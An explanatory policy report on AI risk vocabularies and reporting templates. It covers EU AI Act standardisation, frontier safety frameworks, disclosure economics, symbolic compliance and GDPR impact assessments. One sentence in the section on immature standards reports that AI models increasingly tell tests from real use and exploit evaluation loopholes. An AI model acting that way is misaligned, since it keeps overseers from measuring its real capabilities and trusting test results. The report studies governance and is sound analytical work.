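# Shared Terms and Reporting Templates in AI Governance Before Technical Standards Are Ready

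## What are shared terms and reporting templates, and why use them before standards are ready?

A shared vocabulary is a set of terms whose definitions several organisations have agreed to use. A reporting template is a fixed set of headings or questions that organisations complete, either voluntarily or because they are required to. Governments and companies now use both to describe the risks of AI models, and they mostly adopted them before anyone had settled how to measure those risks or how much risk to accept.

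Suppose that two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) each release a model and report a "high" cyber risk. The first company means that its model, without safeguards, completed hacking tasks that would take a skilled professional a day. The second means that it expects serious damage from misuse even with its safeguards in place. The second report is far more worrying, but a reader who sees only the word "high" cannot tell that, or whether the two companies ran similar tests. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found real differences of this kind. The published safety policies of five large developers had similar outlines but differed in terminology, process and implementation.

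Agreeing on what "high" means would solve part of this problem. The reader would still not know how either company tested its model, and neither company would have to act on the result.

### Five instruments

People in policy debates tend to use the word "standards" for several different things. The table separates them by what each one specifies, using cyber risk as the example. The entries are illustrations and are not taken from any actual rule.

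| Instrument | What it fixes | Applied to cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Words | "High cyber risk" means that a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help |
| Reporting template | Questions | "Which hacking tests did you run, with what tools, and what did you change after seeing the results?" |
| Process duty | Steps | The developer must assess cyber risk before release, and a named executive must sign the assessment |
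| Technical standard | Methods | Testers give every model the same hacking tasks, tools and time limit, and score the results the same way |
| Binding threshold | Outcomes | No developer may release a model that completes more than half of the tasks without extra safeguards; a regulator fines any that does |

A binding threshold depends on the other instruments more than they depend on it. A regulator cannot fairly punish a company for scoring above 50% on a test if each company runs its own version of the test. A template does not require a common test, since a company can report which tests it ran even if no two companies ran the same ones. Shared terms and templates come first largely because people can agree on them without agreeing on a measurement.

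Real documents mix these instruments. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is formally a technical standard, but most of it describes a process for finding hazards, estimating and controlling risks, and checking that the controls work. According to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the acceptable level open. Even a finished standard can therefore leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Many developers' own safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises extra evaluation or safeguards. The developer usually picks these levels, and no outside authority has to penalise a breach, so the thresholds are less binding than they look.

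### What makes a standard immature

Ziosi and colleagues describe international standards as documents that recognised bodies approve by consensus and that set common, repeatable rules. Fields like medical devices and aviation have used such standards for decades. In frontier AI, a standard is immature when a document or draft exists, but two competent people following it could not rely on reaching the same answer, or on that answer being meaningful.

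The most basic gap is in measurement. A model's score on hacking tasks depends on which tasks the testers choose, what software they let the model use, how many attempts they allow and how much computing power they use, and there are no agreed settings for these. Measurement has also become harder as models have advanced. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if a standard fixed every setting.

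It is also hard to get from a test result to an estimate of real-world harm. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, but nobody could turn the test results into a probability of an attack. Ziosi and colleagues found the same gap in written policies, which often don't state how an evaluation result translates into the severity and likelihood of a risk. A standard for the strength of a steel beam rests on a long record of beams that held or failed, and no comparable record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI.

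The last difficulty is speed, because AI can change faster than standards bodies review their standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes AI standards jointly with ISO, has review periods of three to twelve years. Bengio and colleagues reported that in a single year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

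US export controls in the 1990s show what happens when a rule lags this far behind. They restricted "high-performance computers", defined by a fixed number of operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, recounts that the government had to update the number six times within a decade, and that the controls still grew steadily less effective. A binding legal threshold like this one is harder to amend than a voluntary standard, but standards committees can also make the mistake of treating a changing technology as fixed.

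### Where standardisation stands in late 2026

The European Union offers the clearest test of whether standards can keep up, because its main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, was designed to rely on them. The law states requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards translate those requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission requests these standards, and European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write them. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal duty, which is known as a "presumption of conformity".

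European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, the bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft gets a positive result in its public enquiry, the bodies publish it without a formal vote and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. First editions may therefore appear with known objections unanswered.

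The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, about eighteen months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards. It covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. This is a sensible place to begin, but a company could have an exemplary quality system and still lack an agreed way to test a model for cyber risk.

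As of October the other harmonised standards were still in development. The risk management draft was in public enquiry in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in progress from the responsible committee. Only one of the 18 carries a presumption of conformity under the AI Act; the others include technical reports and a standard on the competence of "professional AI ethicists". On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process.

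The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation's preamble cites the delay in standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

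The same regulation made a smaller change concerning templates. The original Act gave the Commission the power to impose one harmonised template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The amendment removes that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is that each provider can fit the plan to its own organisation. However, plans will probably be harder to compare if companies choose their own headings, a drawback the preamble does not discuss.

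All of this concerns high-risk systems. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, by October 2026. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity.

Work elsewhere is no further along on the questions that matter most here. ISO and IEC have published AI standards on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), but Ziosi and colleagues judge that the risk management standards often remain abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working more directly on measurement. In July 2026 it unveiled an evaluation platform that will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation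 platform*). On 24 November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), an initial public draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### The vocabularies and forms already in use

Several AI vocabularies already exist. ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022, defines general concepts such as AI system, machine learning, robustness, transparency, provider and user. It was published four months before ChatGPT was released and does not define "frontier model" or "capability threshold".

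ISO 31073, also from 2022, covers risk management in any industry. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and risk criteria as the terms of reference against which an organisation judges how significant a risk is. That definition of risk suits a company thinking about its own goals. ISO and IEC's guide for writers of safety standards, Guide 51, instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Two developers could therefore each follow an ISO definition and still mean different things by "risk". The difference matters for the European draft on risk management, which covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights but excludes risks that organisations themselves face.

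NIST's 2023 glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, collects definitions from existing sources, often several for one term, so it is more useful for recording disagreement than for resolving it. NIST also has a more specialised taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems. NIST (2026) issued a new draft of it in November, aimed at "establishing a common language" to inform later standards. The draft uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the 2025 edition used "AI", so a reader searching both editions for the same concept has to know that NIST changed its term for the whole subject.

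Three reporting practices matter most for what follows:

- **Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs)** are written assessments that an organisation must make before it processes personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk to people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation made them compulsory from May 2018, building on older and mostly voluntary privacy impact assessments.
- **Model cards** are short structured documents about a single AI model, covering its uses, training, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in a paper of 2018.
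- **Frontier safety frameworks** are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, other companies promised their own at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### Why not wait?

The case for starting early is partly practical. Companies release new models every few months, and the EU has not even requested a standard for general-purpose models. If regulators waited for settled methods, they would receive years of reports that nobody could compare. People also need a shared vocabulary to write standards, so some of this work has to come first anyway. Ziosi and colleagues add that new fields commonly begin with in-house practices and terms, and that moving towards firmer common structures is healthy.

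Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too soon, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Shared terms and templates seem to let governments act early with less risk of entrenching a bad measure, because they commit nobody to a number and a form is easier to revise than a statute.

The case for adopting shared terms early is strongest while the terms are easy to change, and it weakens as laws and contracts come to depend on them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, warns about the effects of putting a term into legislation. A definition there decides whom the law covers, and courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists intended. If the term was a poor proxy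 for the danger lawmakers had in mind, or becomes one as the technology changes, the law regulates the wrong thing. Early on, people also know least about which terms will last.

It is also unclear whether words and forms change what AI developers do when no binding threshold backs them, and how anyone would know. This question underlies the rest of the report. Convergence on the same headings doesn't show a change in conduct, because companies can adopt a heading without changing any decisions. Better evidence would be a test that a developer ran in order to complete the form, or a release that it delayed after writing down an answer. A comparison between similar organisations with and without the form would be better still, but such comparisons are hard to find because a new form usually arrives with a new law, a scandal or a newly hired compliance team, any of which might have changed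 conduct by itself. Completed forms are the most plentiful evidence, but the people who wrote them had an interest in looking careful.

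## How could common words and forms change what a developer does?

A reporting template that carries no penalty can affect a release only if someone at the company uses its terms, looks up the answers or worries about who will read them. This could happen in four ways: developers may settle on one meaning for a term; a question may lead staff to examine something they hadn't before; customers, investors and critics may compare the answers; and lawyers may later copy the terms into contracts and statutes. These depend on different people and produce different evidence, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

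### Settling on one meaning

Suppose the two developers that meant different things by "high" cyber risk want to warn each other when a model shows a dangerous hacking ability. The first developer already uses scale A, which rates the model without its safeguards. The second already uses scale B, which rates it with them, and neither wants to retrain its staff. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the first number in each pair is the first developer's.

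| | Second developer uses A | Second developer uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First developer uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each company would like the other to switch, but both prefer either scale to a mismatch. Once both use A, neither gains by switching alone, since the second developer would drop from 2 to 0. The same holds for B. The difficulty is reaching agreement on either scale. If the companies choose without any shared signal, the game has a third equilibrium, in which each picks its own favourite three times out of five. They then match only 48% of the time and average a payoff of 1.2 each, which is worse than the 2 a company gets when both use the scale it likes less.

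A published vocabulary that names scale A can settle this without penalties, because each developer expects the other to follow it and so does best by following it too. Who publishes it hardly matters, as long as each developer knows that the other has seen it.

This result depends on the assumption that a mismatch is worth zero, but a developer may benefit from being hard to compare. If a mismatch were worth 2.5 to the second developer, it would abandon scale A even after the vocabulary came out, and if a mismatch were worth more than 3, it would abandon either scale. Coordination is therefore most plausible for terms such as incident categories, where a misunderstanding hurts everyone, and least plausible for terms that would rank the companies.

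To test whether a shared vocabulary improves coordination, a researcher could ask safety staff at several companies to label the risk in the same written test results, before and after the vocabulary is introduced. If it helps, their labels should agree more afterward. If every company adopts the word "high" but their staff still label the same results differently, they are using the word to mean different things. Even a success would be modest, because agreeing on a label changes how people read a warning but doesn't necessarily change which models a developer releases.

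### Sending staff to look

A question has a more direct effect if answering it takes work. For example, an employee filling out a reporting template might not know the answer to "Did you test the model with internet access?" She learns from the evaluation team that nobody ran that test, so the team runs it. Someone who can delay the release then gets the result early enough to act on it, and does so.

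Each of these steps can fail. The employee can write "not applicable" or paste in the answer for the previous model, and the result can arrive a week after launch. Dates are therefore useful evidence. A test that began after the question arrived, followed by a fix, would suggest that the question changed what the developer did. Answers assembled entirely from existing documents, or forms completed after the release decision, would suggest that it did not.

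A question that changes what developers do may later look useless in such evidence. Once staff expect the question, they run the relevant test before anyone opens the form, and the form records what they would now do anyway. A researcher who studies the form in its fifth year might find no new tests and wrongly conclude that the question never had an effect.

A form can also discourage testing. If it covers only the results of tests the developer ran, a developer that fears a bad result can skip the test and still complete the form truthfully.

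### Letting outsiders compare

Common words and forms could also change what a developer does by influencing readers outside the company. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cycle from earlier research on public disclosure by Archon Fung and colleagues. Information changes what readers do, and their behaviour then changes what the disclosing company does in a way that serves the policy goal. For example, a bank choosing between two AI models might compare the developers' answers on security testing and reject the model that was tested less. If the rejected developer then tests more, the cycle is complete. The cycle fails if the bank never reads the answers, or if the developer improves only its wording and not its testing.

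All this assumes that developers will report unfavourable results. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a developer loses 1 unit by reporting such a result, after counting any credit it earns for honesty. If it leaves the result out, outsiders notice with probability *p*, and it then loses 5 units. The expected loss from leaving it out is 5*p*, so the developer does better by reporting only if *p* is greater than 0.2.

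With those costs fixed, a form helps only if it makes omissions easier to notice. An empty box under the heading "Safety evaluations" barely does this, because a reader cannot tell whether the developer left out a result or never ran the test. If *p* is 0.05, the expected loss from silence is 0.25 and the developer stays quiet. Suppose the form instead has a separate row for each of a dozen named tests and permits "not run" as an answer. If that raises *p* to 0.3, the expected loss rises to 1.5 and the developer does better to report. Raising *p* from 0.05 to only 0.15 would expose three times as many omissions, but the developer would still stay quiet.

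The losses can change as well. In general, candour is the better choice only when *p* exceeds the loss from candour divided by the loss from a discovered omission. If competitors stay silent and a candid company looks worse beside them, the loss from candour might be 2, and *p* would have to exceed 0.4. The game also leaves out lying. A developer can fill every row with false answers, and a better layout will not expose them unless somebody can check them.

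### Three places where disclosure breaks down

Shen and colleagues wrote about training data, but their analysis applies to most reporting forms. They identify three fallacies in current policy, each involving a different point at which a disclosure can fail to have its intended effect. Their main example is AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data.

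The *specification gap* is the mismatch between a policy's goal and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but a "yes" doesn't tell a novelist whether the developer trained on her book. She would need to query the dataset for it. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and found no current policy that requires it. A safety template has the same gap if it only requires a developer to report whether it tested for cyber risk when readers need to know how.

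The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the rules require and what anyone checks. AI policy often takes food labels as its model, but their enforcement record is poor. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that labels on 48% of products misstated the vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading ones. Enforcement of AB 2013 looks weaker still. The law names no agency to enforce it, and the state law that will probably apply caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules. Full disclosure may also help copyright owners to sue. In the game described above, a developer therefore has much to lose by being candid,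 is unlikely to be caught if it isn't, and would face only a small penalty. Shen and colleagues accept that it might rationally decide not to comply.

The *impact gap* remains even when the answers are relevant and true. For disclosure to work, readers have to understand the information and have an alternative to switch to, and the company has to respond as policymakers intended. US home loans come with about 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. If every capable model were trained on the same scraped web pages, a customer who objects to scraping would have no alternative. Companies can also respond in unintended ways. After US rules required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since a company risks less by over-reporting than by leaving it out. An AI developer could likewise protect itself by declaring that every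 model "may pose cyber risk", without giving readers any useful information.

This case rests mainly on legal analysis and analogies with food and finance, with little measurement of how AI developers behave. Shen and colleagues still favor templates. They count the lack of a common format among the faults of AB 2013, and recommend standard reporting on a single website, with journalists, academics and nonprofits interpreting the results for everyone else.

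### What a single scale leaves out

Comparison has a downside even when it works. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) uses "commensuration" to mean comparing different things by a common metric. Timmermans and Epstein (2010), reviewing the sociology of standards, similarly describe the aim of standards as making the world equivalent across cultures, time and geography.

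A template could give the same "high" rating to a model that gives a novice a small chance of making a dangerous pathogen and to one that makes phishing emails almost free to produce. The first harm is rare and perhaps irreversible, while the second is constant and mostly recoverable. The rating hides these differences, as well as who suffers from each harm. A developer that wants a lower rating will work on whatever the scale happens to measure.

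Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration, the measurement of different things on a common scale, as a form of power. Whoever chooses the metric decides which differences matter. A scale that measured damage in dollars would rank a bank fraud far above the surveillance of a few dissidents. A developer can also refuse a common scale out of self-interest, because insisting that its safeguards are unique makes it impossible to rank. Asking for a short description beside each rating keeps some of the detail that would otherwise be lost, but makes comparison slower.

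### Later use in contracts and law

Voluntary terms may later gain legal force when a customer's lawyer or a legislator needs a definition and copies one already in use. A company that breaks a promise worded in those terms can then face a lawsuit or a fine.

US privacy enforcement offers some precedents. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used industry custom as its baseline in data security cases. The FTC alleged that the advertising company ValueClick had not encrypted sensitive information consistently with industry standards, and it made a similar complaint about encryption against the drug maker Eli Lilly. No statute had to specify the type of encryption, because companies had already settled on one.

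Evidence to confirm this route for AI would be a contract or statute that uses a template's wording, and a developer that changed its conduct when the clause took effect. The route fails if lawmakers write their own definitions or would have passed the same rule without the earlier vocabulary. Even where it succeeds, much of the change in conduct is due to the binding rule, which the vocabulary made quicker to write.

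Some companies will try to shape the terms that later bind them. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the example of car makers, who tried to influence public opinion about what makes a desirable car, legal standards for a satisfactory one, and court rulings on when a car is good enough to spare its maker liability. Early terms can also lock in a poor definition. A subtler problem is that courts and regulators may accept the form itself as proof of good conduct, and several older theories suggest that they often will.

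### Forms that protect the organisation

Meyer and Rowan, two sociologists then at Stanford, proposed that organisations adopt formal procedures partly because outsiders regard them as proper, and not only to coordinate people, which was the usual explanation. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many procedures that seem to have little effect on the work. An organisation with the expected offices, policies and vocabulary looks responsible, and so attracts money and trust whether or not the procedures improve anything. For example, a No Smoking sign helps a building's owner to avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Similarly, an economic forecast that nobody in the organisation reads or believes can reassure investors and later help to show that a failed plan was prudent.

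Such procedures often get in the way of the actual work, and Meyer and Rowan write that inspecting the work closely would make "public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Organisations therefore let a gap open between the formal procedures they display and what they do, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers delegate to professionals and do not check closely. Goals become vague, and hospitals, for example, "treat" patients while nobody publishes cure rates. Outsiders take credentials at face value because that is easier than inspecting the work. Organisations across an industry end up with similar formal structures but very different practices.

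Meyer and Rowan also predict where decoupling should be worst. When buyers can easily judge a product, they gain the power to inspect it, and the organisation has to perform. Decoupling is more common where methods are uncertain and output is hard to appraise, as in Meyer and Rowan's example of research and development units. Frontier AI safety fits that description closely. The lack of agreed measurements is the main reason for starting with words and templates, but it is also why this theory predicts that they will be ceremonial. That could change, since Meyer and Rowan note that organisations move along this range when people redefine what counts as good output. Better tests could therefore lead developers to fill in the same template more honestly.

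Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and illustrations, and suggested experiments that others might run. In decoupled organisations, displays of good faith can commit staff to making things work behind the scenes, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether this outweighs the inefficiency.

#### When courts accept the symbol

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the argument to law. To explain why substantial inequality at work persisted fifty years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, she described a process she called *legal endogeneity*, in which the companies a law regulates end up defining what compliance means. Waldman recounts the stages of this process. The law banned discrimination without defining it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap, and treated the task as reducing the risk of lawsuits. They created anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and diversity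 offices, which spread from company to company. Disputes then went to these internal bodies, and employers used the procedures to fend off claims. In the last stage, judges first mentioned the procedures, then treated them as relevant evidence, and finally accepted their existence as enough to show compliance.

*Symbolic compliance* is the use of such visible structures to signal that a company obeys the law. A company can adopt them sincerely, and an equal opportunity policy may do real good if the company enforces it. The problem arises when a court cannot tell that company from one that adopted the same policy but doesn't enforce it.

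Two studies tested the last stage on court records. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to company structures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then examined whether deference affected who won. It counted a judge as deferring only if the judge used a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure worked. In one case, the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this and still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

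By 1999, judges deferred to employers' policies or other structures without examining their adequacy in more than 35% of district court opinions, up from between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 989 opinions that Krieger and colleagues could model, each structure a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of even a partial employee victory. For a structure the judge had examined and found adequate, the odds were about 70% lower. An unexamined policy thus helped an employer nearly as much as one a judge had examined and approved, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

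The pattern held when Krieger and colleagues compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges than conservative ones. This is evidence against the objection that judges who already favoured employers cited the policies as an excuse. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that employers with formal policies discriminated less, in which case some of their employees had weaker claims and the judges' shortcut was partly right. Krieger and colleagues can show that judges did not check, but not how often checking would have changed the result.

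They also report an exception from earlier research. Structures with concrete goals for which someone held the employer accountable, such as timetables for hiring and promotion, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and similar programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, lists questions that the theory leaves open, including when symbolic structures might be effective.

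#### Privacy checklists and audits

Waldman argues that the same thing is happening in privacy law. He interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and found that technology companies often reduced legal duties to checklists and templates. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". This is *box-ticking* in the strict sense, which means completing a form so that it satisfies the requirement but affects no decision. Another former engineer suspected that the privacy team did not want to stand in the way of new designs.

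Outside assessments did not necessarily help. A 2011 settlement with the FTC required Google to obtain regular assessments from an independent professional. Waldman read a redacted copy of the first one and found that it repeated the wording of the FTC's order and cited Google's own statements as evidence that it had a privacy programme. Waldman warns that data protection impact assessments can also become paper trails if staff treat them as ends in themselves.

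A handful of interviews can show that box-ticking happens, but not how common it is, and Waldman concedes that many privacy structures do restrain abusive uses of data. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, a later article, argues that repeated routines such as impact assessments and consent buttons have come to define what regulators and companies think privacy law is, and have crowded out other options. If that is right, a weak form can do harm even when it is filled in truthfully.

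Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that audits impose their own values and often have harmful side effects on the organisation under review. LIRSA's *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, a French seminar summary of his work, attributes the growth of auditing mainly to the checking of control systems. An AI auditor who checked control systems would confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing models, but might never look at a model. Staff would have reason to favour work that leaves a record. For example, a tester could spend a day documenting a known flaw instead of looking for a new one.

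Power has since qualified this view. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, models how the audit trail sustains itself and concludes that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents the model as an answer to critics of the original thesis. The revised position is harder to refute, but it fits the exception that Krieger and colleagues reported. A record's effect depends on whether it is connected to something people have to answer for.

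### What each theory predicts

Uniform headings and fluent answers would be equally consistent with successful coordination and with decoupling. The theories differ more in what they imply about developers' decisions, which outsiders seldom see. The predictions below are inferences from each theory.

| Theory | In completed forms | In decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination on one meaning | Different developers give the same label to the same test result | People who receive a warning act on it without asking what the label means; releases may not change |
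| Questions that send staff to look | Answers include facts that nobody had before the question arrived | Staff run extra tests, and some lead to a fix or a delay |
| Comparison by outsiders | Answers differ in ways that a buyer can use, and include bad news | Buyers switch or demand changes, and developers change the practice as well as the answer |
| Later use in contracts and law | The wording matches contracts and statutes | Developers change their conduct when a clause takes effect, or shortly before |
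| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Forms look alike and contain little that an inspector could check | Practice varies widely between companies with similar forms |
| Symbolic compliance (Edelman, Waldman) | Records multiply as legal risk grows | Releases go ahead as before, and courts or regulators accept the records as proof of care |
| Audit (Power's original thesis) | Forms document procedures in detail and say little about the model | Staff move time towards work that leaves a record |
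| Commensuration (Espeland and Stevens) | Ratings replace descriptions | Developers improve what the scale counts and neglect the rest |
| Disclosure gaps (Shen and colleagues) | Answers are vague, impossible to verify or beside the point | Developers change little unless readers can understand the answers, check them and go elsewhere |

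## What have data protection impact assessments changed?

EU law specifies when an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and what it must cover, but not how much risk is acceptable. If compulsory forms can change conduct without such a limit, there should be some evidence of it after more than eight years of DPIAs.

### The duty in Article 35

Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must complete one before starting any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Three activities always require a DPIA: systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly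 serious decisions about them, large-scale use of criminal records or sensitive data such as health data, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

In other cases the controller has to judge whether a DPIA is needed. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) lists nine criteria that EU regulators published in 2017 as a guide, including scoring people, combining datasets, using data about children or employees, and applying innovative technology. Processing that meets two of the nine will usually need a DPIA. National regulators must also publish lists of processing that needs one, and their first drafts differed over what counted as "high risk". In September 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which EU regulators coordinate, issued 22 opinions on these drafts. It asked some regulators to add activities to their lists and others to remove activities that did not present a high risk.

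Article 35(7) sets four minimum contents. Suppose a company wants to use software to rank job applicants. Its DPIA would have to:

- describe what the software does with applicants' data, and for what purpose;
- assess whether the ranking is necessary and proportionate to that purpose;
- assess the risks to the applicants;
- set out measures to address those risks, such as having a person review every rejection.

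The company must also take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. It must seek the applicants' views "where appropriate", and review the processing if the risk changes.

Article 36 requires a company to consult the regulator before it starts processing data if the DPIA shows a high risk that the company has not managed to reduce. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases. It can also use its other powers, such as banning the processing. Rijo notes that a company that skips a required DPIA or consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

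Read literally, Article 36 would send almost every DPIA to the regulator, because it refers to processing that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce the risk. In practice, regulators expect a consultation only if the risk is still high after the company's safeguards. This is a sensible way to limit their workload, but it means whether the regulator sees the assessment depends on the company's own scoring.

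Organisations commonly score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, often on scales from 1 to 5. Suppose a company treats any score above 12 as high. A data leak with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 4 scores 16, so the company must consult the regulator. If the employee completing the form lowers the likelihood to 3, the score falls to 12 and the project can go ahead without consultation. The company chooses the cut-off as well as the scores, since neither article sets an acceptable level of risk. Article 35 therefore obliges companies to complete a form but leaves most of its content to them, and they have a reason to understate the risk when an accurate score would be near the cut-off.

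### Many formats, then one template

The GDPR prescribes no format for a DPIA, and several soon appeared. The law firm Reed Smith describes a patchwork that includes a French software tool, a German data protection model and a Spanish risk management guide. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, 14 of whom had developed methods for their own organisations or clients. One French consultant wanted a single method for the whole EU.

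The EDPB adopted a common template on 10 March 2026 and published it on 14 April, with a public consultation until 9 June. Using the template is voluntary, as the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) explains. After the consultation, every national regulator is to start adopting it, either as its only template or as a "meta-template" that national forms must align with. The table summarises the seven sections of the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026).

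| Section | What the controller records | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Overview | Who is responsible, the planned launch date, the reason for the DPIA, who wrote it, and when an official approved it | What to leave out of the assessment, with reasons |
| 1. Description | The data, its purposes, and each stage from collection to deletion | How much technical detail to give |
| 2. Legal analysis | The legal basis, why it needs each item of data and for how long, and its existing safeguards | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
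| 3. Necessity and proportionality | Harm that could occur even if everything works as designed, and less intrusive alternatives | How to weigh the benefits against the harm |
| 4. Risk management | Harm from accidents, attacks and misuse; likelihood and severity before and after extra safeguards | The scoring scales and the level of risk it accepts |
| 5. People consulted | The data protection officer's advice and what the controller did about it; the views of people affected | Whether it is appropriate to ask those people |
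| 6. Decision | Abandon the plan, consult the regulator, approve it, or approve it with conditions | Whether to give reasons |

Some of these entries would help a reader spot an assessment done only as a formality. An assessment approved a week after the planned launch date probably did not influence the design. The controller also has to mark each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented. According to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), "implemented" means the safeguard is working in the live system and there is evidence of this, so a company that has only written a policy can't truthfully mark a safeguard as implemented.

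Section 3 is a useful addition because it separates harm that a system causes when it works as intended from harm caused by faults and attacks. A ranking tool that reliably rejects people with career gaps has not malfunctioned, so an employee looking only for security failures would miss the problem. Multiplying severity by likelihood can also give a catastrophic harm a low score, such as 5 out of 25 for a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1. The EDPB corrects for this in a footnote in section 4, where it notes that a controller may have to treat a very severe risk as unacceptable however rare it is.

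The decision is the weakest part because the box for the controller's reasons in Section 6 is optional. A controller can describe its data in great detail and tick "approved" without explaining why it accepted the remaining risks.

Reed Smith welcomes the template's neutrality about methods and expects the template to make DPIAs comparable. The template will make them easier to read side by side, but each company chooses its own scales, so one company's "medium" risk may still be another's "high". Controllers have to explain their scales, so a reader could translate between them with some effort. Reed Smith also criticises the order of the sections, because controllers list most of their safeguards in section 2, before they identify the risks in sections 3 and 4. This makes it easy to list existing safeguards and then identify only the risks they cover.

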